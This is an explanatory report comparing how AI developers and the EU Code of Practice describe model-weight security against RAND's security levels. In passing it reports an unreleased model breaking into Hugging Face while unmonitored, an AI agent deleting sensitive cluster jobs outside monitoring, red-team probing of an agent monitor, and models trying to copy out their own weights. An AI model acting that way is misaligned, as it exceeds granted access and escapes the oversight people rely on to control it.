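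Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Recommending SL4 without promising to reach it avoids that problem, because RAND, not Anthropic, defines SL4. It also leaves Anthropic without a fixed security goal above ASL-3 for its own models.

### The later versions of 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November. According to Anthropic's summaries, none of the revisions changed the recommended security level. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that it remained free to pause. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, more power over outside reviews. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 changed the capability thresholds and some rules for Risk Reports.

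Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps both references to SL4 among its recommendations to the industry, with the same wording, but changes which models they apply to. In version 3.0, the threshold for new kinds of weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a team with expert support. In version 3.4, a model has to replace rare expertise that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new threshold requires a more capable model but less potential harm, since it includes weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19, while version 3.0 referred to weapons that could do far more.

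## How other developers' frameworks describe weight security

Few other developers followed Google and Anthropic in naming a RAND level. METR's December 2025 survey quotes passages on weight security from twelve developers' frameworks, and none of the other ten developers names a RAND level in them. One cites RAND's report, three describe attackers in terms close to RAND's, and the remaining six either rely on general security standards or lists of controls, or specify nothing.

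The table sorts all twelve. It uses the text METR quoted, with newer documents for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

| Class | Developer | Version | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a RAND level | Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 (3.1 adds SL2+) | "goals/principles in line with the RAND framework" |
| Names a RAND level | Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | "roughly in line with RAND SL4", as a recommendation to the industry |
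| Cites RAND without adopting a level | Magic | Published by November 2024 | "based on recommendations in RAND's Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights report" |
| Describes similar attackers without citing RAND | G42 | February 2025 | "concerted attempts, with support from state programs" |
| Describes similar attackers without citing RAND | Microsoft | Current in December 2025 | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" |
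| Describes similar attackers without citing RAND | xAI | 30 December 2025 | "a motivated non-state actor" |
| Other standards or no scale | OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025, and a second framework, May 2026 | "ISO 27001, SOC2, NIST SP 800-53, and FedRAMP" |
| Other standards or no scale | Amazon | Current in December 2025 | "prevent unauthorized access to model weights" |
| Other standards or no scale | Meta | Current in December 2025 | "strictly limited to a small number of experts" |
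| Other standards or no scale | Cohere | February 2025 | "malware, phishing, denial-of-service, insider threats" |
| Other standards or no scale | NVIDIA | Current in December 2025 | "restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" |
| Other standards or no scale | Naver | Current in December 2025 | No passage on weight security |

No Chinese company is among the twelve, so these counts describe only part of the industry.

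### Magic, Microsoft and xAI

Unlike Google, Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for programming, promised measures based on RAND's recommendations but named no level. It will introduce them if its models prove proficient at dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks or AI research. Magic describes the measures only broadly, as robust controls on weights and code and strong limits on access to training systems. They are meant to make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". That sounds like a move from about SL3 to SL4 or beyond, but Magic doesn't say when the change would happen or which capability would trigger it.

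Microsoft comes closest to RAND's wording. If a model poses a high risk, Microsoft requires security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". A system meets RAND's SL3 if it can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insider threats, so the two goals are almost the same. Microsoft may have paraphrased RAND or arrived at the phrase independently.

Microsoft's security goal was also more demanding than Google's at the time. Microsoft rates a model high-risk if it gives someone with, for example, a science or engineering education meaningful help with a known CBRN weapon. Until April 2026, Google recommended only SL2 for a similar capability.

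For models that pose a critical risk, Microsoft lists likely security measures without naming the attackers they are meant to stop. These measures include tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging, and physical limits on bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. RAND requires a physical limit of this kind at SL4. Microsoft acknowledges that security practices for such models need more work and investment, so this part of its framework is closer to a prediction of what it will do than a commitment to do it.

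xAI has a single standard for all its models. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) states that it already has enough security to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. But motivation says little about ability. The phrase fits both a determined hobbyist in OC1 and a crime syndicate in OC3. xAI doesn't specify whether it includes its own employees.

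xAI knew RAND's work in another field. It lists RAND among the organisations that helped it identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where its models should refuse to help. It also guards against a danger outside RAND's scale, which is that a competitor collects large numbers of a model's written reasoning steps and trains another model on them. The competitor can then reproduce much of the model's ability without ever touching the weights.

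### G42's four levels

Among the smaller developers, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has the framework most similar in structure to RAND's. G42 announced the framework on 6 February 2025 (G42, 2025), after signing the Seoul commitments the previous May. The framework has four Security Mitigation Levels, which G42 assigns to models according to their capabilities. G42 defines most of the levels by what an attacker should be unable to do, and the definitions do not mention RAND.

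The table combines the definitions METR quotes with the controls in G42's own summary. The last column is an interpretation based only on the attackers.

| G42 level | Attackers to stop | Controls listed | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None specified; G42 may release the model openly | None specified | None |
| 2 | Any malicious individual or organisation, including organised crime, terrorists and state-sponsored groups | Access controls, red-teaming and simulated attacks | SL3, perhaps SL4 |
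| 3 | Concerted attempts, with state support, to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets | Encryption, access that needs several people's approval, and a zero-trust design, which checks every request even from inside the network | SL4 or SL5 |
| 4 | Concerted attempts, with state support, to steal weights | "Maximum security measures" | SL4 or SL5 |

G42's security levels don't match RAND's levels of the same number. G42 intends its level 2 to make theft "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored groups, which RAND's SL2 does not cover. Treating the two as equivalent would greatly underestimate G42's goal.

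G42's controls are much less ambitious than its goals. Access controls and red-teaming are reasonable at G42's level 2, but RAND would not expect them to stop an intelligence agency. At level 3, where the attacker has a state's support, G42 lists encryption and approval by several people. RAND already asks for similar measures at SL2 and SL3, and its SL4 benchmark goes much further.

G42's levels 3 and 4 are also hard to tell apart. Both should withstand concerted attempts supported by state programmes, and only the level 3 definition mentions algorithmic secrets. G42 evidently wanted level 4 to be stronger, because it assigns level 3 to models that approach capabilities useful to state weapons programmes and reserves level 4 for the highest stakes. RAND separates its top two levels by the staff, time and money a state puts into one operation, but G42 gives no such figures. G42 promises independent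 audits, but an auditor relying on these definitions would have no basis for passing a system at level 3 and failing it at level 4.

### Amazon, Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA

Amazon describes its security technology in more detail than most developers. Its cloud computers have "confidential computing properties natively across the fleet", it encrypts model data, and staff need hardware security tokens to reach that data. Confidential computing is the SL4 measure that RAND considered unready for production. Amazon may have solved part of that problem, or it may use the term for something less demanding than RAND meant. Either way, one advanced measure doesn't put a company at SL4, because an attacker can go around it. Amazon describes the attacker only as "a malicious actor".

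Meta grades security by who may access the model, much as Google did in its first framework. At high risk, Meta limits access to a core research team. At critical risk, it limits access to a small number of experts and adds protections against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta's strongest protection therefore depends partly on what is commercially practicable, whereas RAND's levels depend on how capable an attacker the defences must stop. Meta could still meet its standard even if a spy agency could defeat every commercially practicable defence. For models at moderate risk, security depends on how Meta plans to release them, which makes sense for a company that has let the public download some of its models.

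Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, lists controls such as multi-factor authentication, code reviews and access that expires after use. It also lists types of attack, such as phishing, but not who might carry them out. Both amateurs and intelligence services use phishing, so the list doesn't indicate how skilled an attacker Cohere expects to stop. NVIDIA gives less detail, promising "rigorous security protocols" and access limited to essential staff when a model shows advanced capabilities.

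### OpenAI's list of controls

OpenAI is the most prominent developer that does not use RAND's scale. In its first framework, from December 2023, it promised only that security would be "appropriately tailored" to models with high or critical risk, according to METR's November 2024 survey.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, from April 2025, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. OpenAI divides those controls into six groups:

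- threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how, and updating the answer
- several layers of defence, including data centre security, separated networks and encryption
- access limited to people who need it, with strong authentication and regular reviews
- secure development, including code analysis, vetted suppliers and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure
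- daily operations, including staff on call at all hours, repair of known flaws and red-teaming
- audits by outside firms, with public summaries of the main results

OpenAI aligns these practices with general standards, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security; SOC 2, a type of report in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls; NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of controls; and FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

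It is not quite clear how binding the list is. OpenAI introduces the appendix containing it as "illustrative examples", but states in the security section that it "will require the following practices for High capability models". The second statement is more specific and probably takes precedence for security. Some items are still weak, such as the one stating that access to a High model "may require additional approvals".

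In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but the new document is firmer about weights. It lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. Only authorised staff can reach model parameters through an interface, and OpenAI rate-limits their access. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity inside the company and restricts outgoing connections from the environments where models run.

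Several of these measures resemble RAND's SL3 benchmark. Google's published examples for SL2+ omit two of them, the limit on interface access and approval by several people. A company can therefore describe more of RAND's measures than a competitor without mentioning a RAND level. However, OpenAI gives none of RAND's figures, such as a maximum number of people who can copy the weights.

### What a reader loses and gains without a named level

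Unlike Google, which names the attackers and leaves the controls open, OpenAI names controls and describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". A reader of its framework can't tell whether OpenAI expects to stop a crime syndicate, an intelligence agency or neither.

The standards OpenAI cites don't fill that gap. FedRAMP has several grades, and RAND lists the strictest, FedRAMP High, at SL4. OpenAI doesn't specify a grade, so the one it means could be well below SL4.

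OpenAI's framework also doesn't show whether protection increases with danger. It has one list of security controls for all High models, whether they help a novice make a known pathogen or give every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a skilled engineering assistant. Google recommends different security levels for weapons and for AI research. OpenAI may draw similar distinctions internally, since its staff must write a report for each deployment that matches every route to severe harm with safeguards and security controls. An internal advisory group then assesses whether the protections are sufficient. Google describes a comparable process for deployment but not for weight security, so OpenAI specifies its weight security procedure more fully than Google does, though not its goal.

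The missing level matters most when companies compare themselves with each other. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. These conditions are stricter than Google's. But if OpenAI applied the rule to weight security, it would have to show that its controls were stronger than a competitor's, which is hard without a common scale for ranking them.

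For similar reasons, some critics wanted a named level. In an assessment of companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, noted that OpenAI had not specified security controls at a level such as RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4.

OpenAI's approach has the advantage that outside auditors already know how to check it, whereas no equivalent profession certifies companies against RAND's levels. Suppose the developer of Kestrel commissions a SOC 2 Type II audit, which covers how controls worked over a period of months. The auditor can sample the occasions when someone opened the weights and confirm that a second employee approved each one. The audit would show that the company did what it had described, which is more than an outsider can learn from a statement that security is "generally aligned" with SL3. It would not show whether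 a syndicate with $1 million could have stolen the weights anyway.

### The first model at OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI left its security requirements for Critical models unfinished in 2025. It had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had any. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post that criticised parts of version 2, listed these requirements among the important things OpenAI had yet to work out.

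On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI did not describe these protections or say what kind of attacker they should stop. With graded security levels in its framework, it could at least have said that Astra's weights were moving from one level to the next.

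OpenAI focused much of its attention on a different threat. During a test, another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls meant to ensure that one compromised program can't by itself reach the internet or other internal networks. RAND requires independent layers for a similar reason. OpenAI's controls would also slow a thief trying to copy weights, although the company introduced them mainly to contain its own models.

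OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but it was still applying the existing version. *Path to Astra* identified malicious people using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions as the two routes to severe cyber harm, and did not list theft of the weights.

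Yet someone who stole the weights could get around most of the protections OpenAI described against the first route, including the model's refusals, restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and monitoring for abuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model.

### Whether explicit use is rising

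Two developers now name a RAND level in their frameworks, up from one in November 2024. That month, METR counted three detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and mentioned Magic's in a footnote. Only Google named RAND levels, and it used them for comparison. Google adopted them as recommendations in February 2025, and Anthropic added SL4 to its recommendations a year later.

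The share of frameworks that cite RAND has fallen, however. Three of the four developers in the 2024 survey, all except OpenAI, cited RAND's work in some form. By March 2025, METR (2025) had added Naver, Meta, G42 and Cohere to its list, and by December the total was twelve. None of the eight newcomers cites RAND in the passages on weight security that METR quotes. A framework template from METR specifies "at least RAND SL3 security goals", but none of the eight adopted that wording.

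California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and xAI and OpenAI have both written frameworks with the law in mind. Both companies gave more detail about their controls but still did not adopt a scale for security. xAI kept its sentence about a motivated non-state actor from an earlier version and added three examples of controls: encryption, role-based access and real-time monitoring. OpenAI's document has three tiers for most of the dangerous capabilities it covers but only one list of security measures.

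A simpler distinction between state and non-state attackers is more common than RAND's levels. Anthropic, Magic, G42 and xAI all use some form of this distinction, which resembles RAND's boundary between OC3 and OC4.

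## What is known about whether the levels are met

A developer can write SL3 into its safety framework long before its security could stop a crime syndicate, so frameworks are poor evidence of how well companies protect their model weights today. Developers also publish documents about particular models, a few outsiders have estimated which levels the companies meet, and evaluators have checked some of the companies' claims. Only a small part of this evidence concerns the weights.

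### Google's model cards and safety reports

Google has claimed at least once to meet a RAND level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) covers a model that reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google could not yet tell whether the model had reached the CCL itself, so it added safeguards to the product as a precaution, backed by an internal safety case. It wrote that its security measures for the weights "have already been aligned with RAND SL2", the level its framework gave for this capability.

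It is unclear whether Google strengthened its security between May 2024 and August 2025 or gave the same security a RAND label. In May 2024, it had placed its existing security at level 0 of its own scale, which had no RAND equivalent. The claim also doesn't show which items in RAND's SL2 benchmark were in place, because Google had adopted RAND's goals without the measures.

Google did not repeat the claim for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) concluded that the model had not reached any CCL. By then Google had also decided that Deep Think had not reached the weapons CCL after all. Google's framework recommends security levels only for models that reach a CCL, so Google had no level to report on.

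Gemini 3 Pro came closest to a critical capability level (CCL) in cybersecurity. It passed the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for earlier models. Google judged it below the CCL because it could not complete any of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack.

Google devoted one paragraph of the report to the security of the weights. It listed broad categories, such as physical security, red-teaming and rewards for people who report flaws, and said it was committed to "the highest standards of security". Elsewhere it described a study of manipulation with 610 participants and gave the number of attempts the model had at each cyber challenge. Readers can therefore judge Google's tests of the model much better than its protection of the weights.

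Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' published terms. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's web page on its framework still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. That report came out five months before Google introduced SL2+, so it can't show whether Google has reached the new level. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google promises to assess its adherence at least once a year, with a review by its corporate governance bodies.

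### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes more about how it protects its weights and is more direct about which attackers it can't stop. In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic said it kept its most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, under ASL-3 protections. It believed that most attackers would find it difficult to steal these models' weights, but excluded state-backed attackers and sophisticated insiders from that assessment. It wrote that defending against those attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

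This admission means Anthropic had not reached SL4 and still fell short of SL3 in protecting against insiders. Anthropic did not have to compare its security with SL4, because it judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed either threshold for which it recommends SL4.

Anthropic supported its claim about ASL-3 with a list of ten controls. Some were familiar from its May 2025 report on activating ASL-3, such as limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to the weights. It gave other details too:

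- Employees' devices run only software that the company has approved.
- Only approved devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems that contain weights.
- People with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Technical controls prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even if the sender has valid credentials.

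An inspector with access to the systems could check each of Anthropic's claims about weight security, but a reader has to trust the company. Its appendix on the subject includes no test results, such as how long a red team needed to get data past the limits.

Anthropic also considered a risk that Google had left out of its argument for SL2: a thief might pass the weights to someone who wants to make a weapon. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because the thief would have to make the model widely available before Anthropic noticed and shut it down. This reasoning is plausible if the thief sells access through a public website, but much less so if the thief sends the file to private buyers or posts it where many people can download it.

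Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, excluded the same attackers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity sections, Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defences, so its claim about them is a judgement. Its claim about itself is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to understate its own security.

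The August report also lists ten controls, but Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying the six, so the public list looks stronger than the one its staff see. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes a model's abilities harder to copy through its products.

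In the same report, Anthropic disclosed two incidents relevant to its security, neither of which involved theft of weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models. The contractors had access to one of these models, the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out.

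In the other incident, an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agent, and the company learned of the deletion only because the jobs were gone. The monitoring is meant to detect misbehaving AI systems rather than theft, so the gap doesn't prove that someone could have copied weights unnoticed. But it did leave Anthropic without a record of what some agents were doing on an important cluster.

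### Outside estimates

The most direct outside estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk published that May by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. Thiergart called this a personal estimate of something "not publicly stated anywhere" and did not say which companies were at each level or explain the method, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

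Thiergart also said in the talk that researchers sometimes still stored weights on their laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows weights only on servers, so a company where this happened had not met it. The guess may therefore be too high for some companies, though it could still be right if the laptops were at the companies furthest behind.

Thiergart also mentioned an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Two months after the talk, Google claimed that it met SL2. The incident is consistent with that claim because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, but it shows how much a company can lose to one.

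RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how government and industry could strengthen security. It draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, conducted between January and March. RAND's levels and controls guided the discussions, which focused on the controls that AI companies find hardest to implement and on where government could help. The interviews are therefore better evidence about obstacles than about which levels companies have reached.

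Mitch and colleagues found that leading developers had no consistent approach to security or shared set of standards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of sources, including RAND's report, NIST's catalogue of controls and international standards. Other companies were less open or doubted that their models needed strong protection. RAND concluded that security was probably uneven across the industry. It inferred this from published frameworks and public statements rather than inspections, but the conclusion fits Thiergart's impression that some developers were far behind.

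Google's claim to SL2 and Anthropic's account of ASL-3 are also broadly consistent with Thiergart's estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task force includes security engineers from AI developers, so the estimate may partly reflect the companies' own views of their security. The estimate also predates the models of 2026, which are more attractive to steal.

### Independent checks

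Outsiders have mostly checked what models can do. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had independent groups test the model's knowledge of weapons, its hacking ability and its tendency to deceive. Those tests could not show whether someone could steal the model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 report, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR had access to unpublished material and still found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The review did not cover the appendix on weight security, but its finding gives outsiders reason to want a similar review of Anthropic's other arguments.

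According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar attack on the systems that hold the model weights would be much stronger evidence of whether the levels are met than a list of controls.

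Anthropic could also let an outsider check the caveats it withholds. It did something similar for a pilot risk report, showing METR all the text it had removed and asking whether the removals were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not used it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, work inside the company. They would be well placed to examine weight security if their remit covers it.

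Anthropic said it had tried to align its security broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which is a weaker claim than having passed an audit. Even passing such an audit would not place a company on RAND's scale. Stelling and colleagues rated only what companies had written in their frameworks, so their ratings do not show whether the companies meet the levels.

Other dangerous industries don't leave verification to the companies alone. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemical plants and health records. They found that a regime works less well if its leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement is weak. Under their strictest proposal for AI, a new government institute would inspect developers in person, and developers would also undergo independent government penetration tests. They thought this offered the best chance of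 defending against states but would impose the highest costs on industry.

### What an outsider can conclude from a stated level

If the developer of Kestrel, a hypothetical model, announces that it protects the model's weights at SL3, outsiders learn that the company believes its defences can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders. They can compare this claim with the level in the company's framework and check it against new evidence. For example, if a former employee reveals that hundreds of engineers could download the weights, the company will have to explain how it stops insiders.

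The outsider can't conclude from the announcement that the company follows RAND's SL3 benchmark or that anyone has tested its defences. It may not apply to copies of Kestrel on a cloud provider's computers. The company may also no longer be at SL3 if, six months later, it moves Kestrel to a new data centre or gives another 200 people access.

A year without a publicly known theft is only weak evidence that the claim is true. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the outsider initially thinks the claim is 50 percent likely to be true. Suppose also that the chance of theft in a year is 5 percent if the claim is true and 25 percent if it is false, and that half of all thefts become public. The chance of a year with no publicly known theft is then 97.5 percent if the claim is true and 87.5 percent if it is false. After such a year, the probability that the claim is true is 0.975 / (0.975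 + 0.875), or about 53 percent, up from 50 percent.

An outsider would learn more from a published test. Suppose a team with the resources of an OC3 attacker would fail 90 percent of the time against a system at SL3, but 40 percent of the time against one that isn't. If the outsider initially put the probability that the system is at SL3 at 50 percent, a single failed attack would raise it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69 percent. The developer could publish the team's budget, starting access and result without revealing how any of its defences work.

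## RAND's levels in government guidance and the EU Code of Practice

A regulator can demand evidence that a company would never publish, but it needs a standard for judging that evidence. The European Union nearly adopted RAND's SL3 as that standard. The December 2024 and March 2025 drafts of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI named SL3, but the final text of July 2025 did not. Instead, each company that signs the Code decides, within broad limits, which attackers its security should stop.

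### The legal duty behind the Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity protection. The law calls these "models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Act does not define adequate protection. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the Code of Practice to fill in such details, after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups.

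The Code is voluntary and, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, creates no binding obligations of its own. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act but can show compliance in another way. Signing gives a company a ready-made way to show compliance, so a security level named in the Code would have influenced companies without being law.

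### From the SL3 benchmark to the SL3 goal

The first draft, from November 2024, described weight security in general terms. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the draft covered protecting weights in storage, in transit and in use, along with access control, red-teaming and outside reviews. Some respondents wanted more concrete requirements, so the drafters specified a security level in the next version and wrote that they expected feedback on it.

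The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, completed in December 2024, would have committed signatories to stopping well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". RAND's benchmark is a list of measures, so on a strict reading signatories would have needed honeypots, two independent security layers and a limit of 20 people who can copy the weights. The drafters may have been using "benchmark" loosely, since their own list of measures included none of those three.

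Companies objected to the list. In a *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers called the security commitment overly prescriptive and said it relied on untested controls. They wanted the drafters to delete the measures on stored weights and on access to weights, arguing that existing intellectual property rules already covered them. They also criticised the draft for requiring weights to be kept on dedicated devices "rather than focusing on outcome-based security goals". Another industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, also asked for the Code to set outcomes instead of prescribing measures, and to leave the detail to technical standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53.

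The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and turned the security measures into illustrative examples. The drafters said they were responding to feedback about prescriptiveness. Google had made the same distinction a month earlier, when it adopted RAND's principles but not the benchmarks, though the drafters did not cite Google's framework as a reason.

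The third draft was stricter than the second about state attackers. The second had only encouraged companies that expected such attackers to aim for SL4 or above. The third required companies that could reasonably foresee threats from "RAND OC4-level adversaries" to research and implement security in line with at least SL4. It also added AI systems to the insiders a company must guard against, because a model running inside a company might try to copy its own weights out.

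### The final text

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, published on 10 July 2025, does not name any RAND level. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its protections should stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". When setting this goal, the signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

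The table compares the three versions. The row on RAND tiers is an interpretation, except that the third draft names OC4 itself.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND level | SL3 benchmark | At least the SL3 goal or equivalent | None |
| Attackers to stop | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | Well-resourced, motivated non-state adversaries, including human and AI insiders | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers |
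| Nearest RAND tiers | OC3 | OC3, and OC4 if foreseeable | Insiders in OC3, and outsiders anywhere from OC1 to OC3 |
| State attackers | Encouragement to reach SL4 or above | At least SL4 if the company foresees OC4 threats | Covered if the company expects them |
| Specific measures | A list that signatories commit to | Illustrative examples | A list that signatories follow or replace with equivalents |
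| What the company protects | Weights and related assets, such as algorithmic insights | The same, plus training data and code | Models and the physical infrastructure that holds them |

The final text also drops the words "well-resourced". Hobbyists and crime syndicates are both "non-state external threats", so the phrase sets no minimum for the attacker's skill or budget. If Kestrel's developer set a goal of stopping only lone hackers and dishonest employees, an official could have rejected it under the third draft because SL3 must also stop crime syndicates. Under the final text, the official would have to argue that Kestrel's capabilities call for protection against a stronger attacker.

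The official would have some grounds for that argument, because signatories also commit to keeping the risks from theft acceptable. A security goal that ignored crime syndicates could fall short of that commitment if a syndicate was likely to steal a dangerous model. But this depends on a judgement about the particular model, whereas SL3 would have set the same minimum for every signatory.

### Why the drafters removed SL3

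The drafters explained in the third draft why they had moved from measures to goals. The final chapter has no notes on changes and doesn't explain why they removed SL3.

Industry pressure is an obvious possible explanation. Several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* (2025), and a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers reject it. Complaints continued after the third draft, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* the day after the draft's release.

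But the objections in the two industry papers don't explain this change well. Both papers criticised prescribed measures, and neither criticised SL3 as a goal. The joint paper asked for outcome-based security goals, and SL3 became one in the third draft. The final text then moved away from that approach by removing the named goal and making the list of measures firmer.

A better explanation may be that many companies could not have met SL3 in time. Thiergart estimated in a talk published in May 2025 that most leading developers were just finishing SL2. Google's framework recommended SL2 for models that help with weapons. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard came closer to SL3, but from May 2025 it no longer covered threats from employees who could get access to the weights. Both companies had drawn on RAND's work, but neither's stated standard for models that help with weapons would have satisfied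 the third draft.

The SL3 requirement would also have applied to every model with systemic risk, a category that depends largely on the amount of computation used in training. Developers' frameworks, by contrast, reserve stronger security for models that cross a capability threshold. The third draft let companies prioritize their riskier models but still made SL3 the minimum for every model with systemic risk. The final text tied the Security Goal to capabilities, which restored some of the gradation that a single required level had removed.

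These explanations rest on the timing and content of the documents, since the Code doesn't record the drafters' reasons. Although the final Code no longer includes RAND's level, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based on that Code, still uses SL3 as an example while noting that the Code doesn't prescribe its mitigations.

### The security measures in the appendix

The final Code lists security measures in a five-part appendix. A signatory can depart from a listed measure, for instance because its computer systems are organised differently, but must then adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective. The table's comparison with RAND is an interpretation.

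| Part of the appendix | Main measures | Comparison with RAND |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, a zero-trust design, email filtering, rules on removable media, regular software updates | Mostly ordinary corporate security, close to SL1 and SL2 |
| Protection of unreleased weights | A register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, 256-bit encryption, decryption only in temporary memory, confidential computing "as appropriate", restricted access to data centres | Mostly SL2, but confidential computing is an SL4 measure |
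| Access through interfaces | Access only for approved people and software, with checks at least every six months; security reviews of interfaces; limits on output; few people with less restricted access | Close to SL3, without RAND's figures |
| Insider threats | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes around models, checks of training data for tampering | Background checks match SL3; the measures against AI sabotage and tampering go beyond RAND's scale |
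| Assurance | Red-teaming, rewards for reported flaws, tests of staff integrity, intrusion detection, an incident response team, and outside reviews if the company lacks expertise | Mostly SL2, but integrity tests are an SL4 measure |

The appendix does not match any single RAND level. Its requirements for outside reviews are weaker than those of SL2, where RAND makes such reviews mandatory, yet it includes two measures that RAND reserves for SL4. It omits three parts of RAND's SL3 benchmark: honeypots, two-person approval of sensitive changes, and independent security layers. It limits the number of people with direct access to the weights but gives no maximum, so an inspector could confirm that a limit exists but would have no figure to compare it with.

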